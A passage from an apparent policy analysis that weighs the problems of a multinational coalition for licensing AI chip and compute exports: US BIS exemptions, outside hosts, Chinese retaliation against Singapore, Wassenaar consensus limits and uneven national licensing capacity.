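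The United States would still have some reason to agree to the exemption. BIS says that the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and faster approvals by partners would help to sell it. BIS could also withdraw the exemption and require US licences again if Singapore approved too freely. The United States might accept this for a few close partners, but the November rule moved in the other direction.

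Hosts outside the coalition could attract the business that members refuse. The coalition's main protection is that these hosts need chips. Members could license new shipments to an outside host only if the provider agreed to the coalition's rules, much as US licences already carry conditions. This works as long as the best chips depend on members' technology, but it does little about machines already installed or chips made entirely in China.

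The coalition could also drive hosts away by demanding too much loyalty. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft US letter from August warning 35 countries that had signed Pax Silica or a related AI statement that they could not also join China's rival framework. A country that trades heavily with both powers might accept a shared licensing procedure but refuse to choose between them. A computing coalition should therefore require its members to have equivalent controls, without restricting their other agreements.

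Taking the lead would expose a small state to Chinese retaliation. Today, a Singaporean provider that refuses a Chinese-owned customer can point to US law, but under the allocation it would be following Singapore's own law. China would find it harder to call the measure improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, because Singapore would be regulating its own company. But China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also covers discriminatory measures by any foreign state, and Singapore would become the obvious target. Publishing refusals only as coalition decisions would spread the political backlash among the members, though probably not remove it.

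Requiring consensus could stop the coalition from acting. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, so it can block new controls that the other members want. A coalition based on Wassenaar would also leave out Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are important hosts and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Individual licences would not need consensus under the illustrative allocation, because the lead state decides and a panel settles disputes by majority. The members would still need a way to raise the threshold as chips improve. A two-thirds vote would be faster than consensus, but some governments would need parliamentary approval for each change.

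Licensing offices also differ in size and experience. A small state may have nobody who can trace a Chinese company's ownership or judge what a cluster can train. It could ask another member to assess the application but keep the final decision, and members could pay for a shared technical staff. It is harder to help a state that has the skills but is unwilling to refuse licences. Any government that wants to keep attracting data centre investment, as Malaysia's does, has a reason to approve profitable customers. The register would let other members see a pattern of such approvals, and BIS could respond by ending the exemption.
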